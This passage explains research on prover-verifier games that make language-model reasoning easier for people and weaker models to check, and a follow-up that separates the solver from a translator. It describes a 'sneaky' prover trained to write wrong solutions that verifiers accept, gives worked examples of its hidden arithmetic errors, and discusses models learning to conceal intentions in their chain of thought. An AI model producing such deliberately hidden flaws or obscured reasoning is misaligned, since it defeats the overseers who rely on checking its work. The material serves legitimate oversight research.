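Developers can also train models to write reasoning that is easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with maths problems for schoolchildren in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). They first trained a model only to get the right final answers. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging these heavily optimised solutions as in judging less optimised ones.

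Prover-verifier training adds a second model, the verifier, which learns to predict whether a solution is right. In the main experiments, the verifier's original training used about a thousandth of the computing power used for the prover's. The prover is then trained in two roles. In the *helpful* role, it is rewarded for right answers that the verifier scores highly, and in the *sneaky* role, for wrong answers that the verifier scores highly. In the next round, the researchers train a new verifier on a mixture that includes the latest solutions, which makes earlier tricks less effective.

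The sneaky prover in effect produces partly correct but unsound reasoning. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly calculated that Shawna is 9 but then gave five times 9 as 36. In the third round, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. Both multiplications are right, so a reader has to go back to the problem to find the mistake.

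Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate short portions of the sneaky solutions. The average rating rose over the rounds, but the lowest rating in each solution stayed very low, so the solutions were improving everywhere except at the flaw. People also became worse at recognising them as wrong, though this result comes from a pilot study that the researchers say had design flaws. They suggest using such solutions to train critique models, which need examples of realistic errors.

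By contrast, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly as training went on, and by the end they were as easy to judge as the solutions from before training. Nobody had trained the prover on human judgements of clarity, so writing for a small model seems to have made the text easier for people as well. Training became unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't become more robust and the solutions were hard to read. The researchers didn't tune these versions thoroughly, so better settings might change these results.

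The clearer solutions were less accurate, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. The helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as the model trained only for correct answers. A company that can test every answer automatically has little reason to accept this loss, but someone who has to judge each answer by reading it may be better off with a model that makes more mistakes if those mistakes are easier to spot.

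Like RLVR, the method judges correctness by the final answer, which is an important limitation when reasoning is unsound. A false-positive solution counts as a success for the helpful prover if the verifier also gives it a high score, though clear writing should at least make the bad steps easier to see. The method also needs problems with known answers, and the researchers tested it on only one set, which was fairly easy.

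### Separating the solution from the explanation

Part of the legibility tax may come from using one text for two purposes. A model needs its chain of thought to solve the problem, and the reader needs a clear argument for the answer. Kirchner and colleagues suggested using a different model for each. Kim and Lee develop this idea in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026). They first train a solver to be as accurate as possible, then leave it unchanged and train a translator to rewrite its solutions in a form that a weaker system can check. The translator has to keep the solver's answer, so training the translator for clarity doesn't make the solver less accurate.

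If the solver's answer is wrong, a good translator should make the error easier to see. A translator rewarded only for convincing readers would make it harder to see, as the models did in Wen and colleagues' study of RLHF. Kim and Lee therefore design the training game so that its equilibria, where no player gains by changing strategy, correspond to translators that are both faithful and checkable, though real training may not reach an equilibrium.

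A translated solution can show that an answer is right, but it doesn't reliably show how the solver found it. Overseers who want to know whether a model is cheating or hiding something have to read the original chain of thought. Kirchner and colleagues see a reason not to train that chain of thought to look good, since doing so could teach a model to conceal its intentions. But avoiding such training doesn't guarantee that people can read the chain of thought, as they found when they trained a model only for right answers. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, had become less monitorable, which means overseers can learn less about the model's behaviour by reading it.
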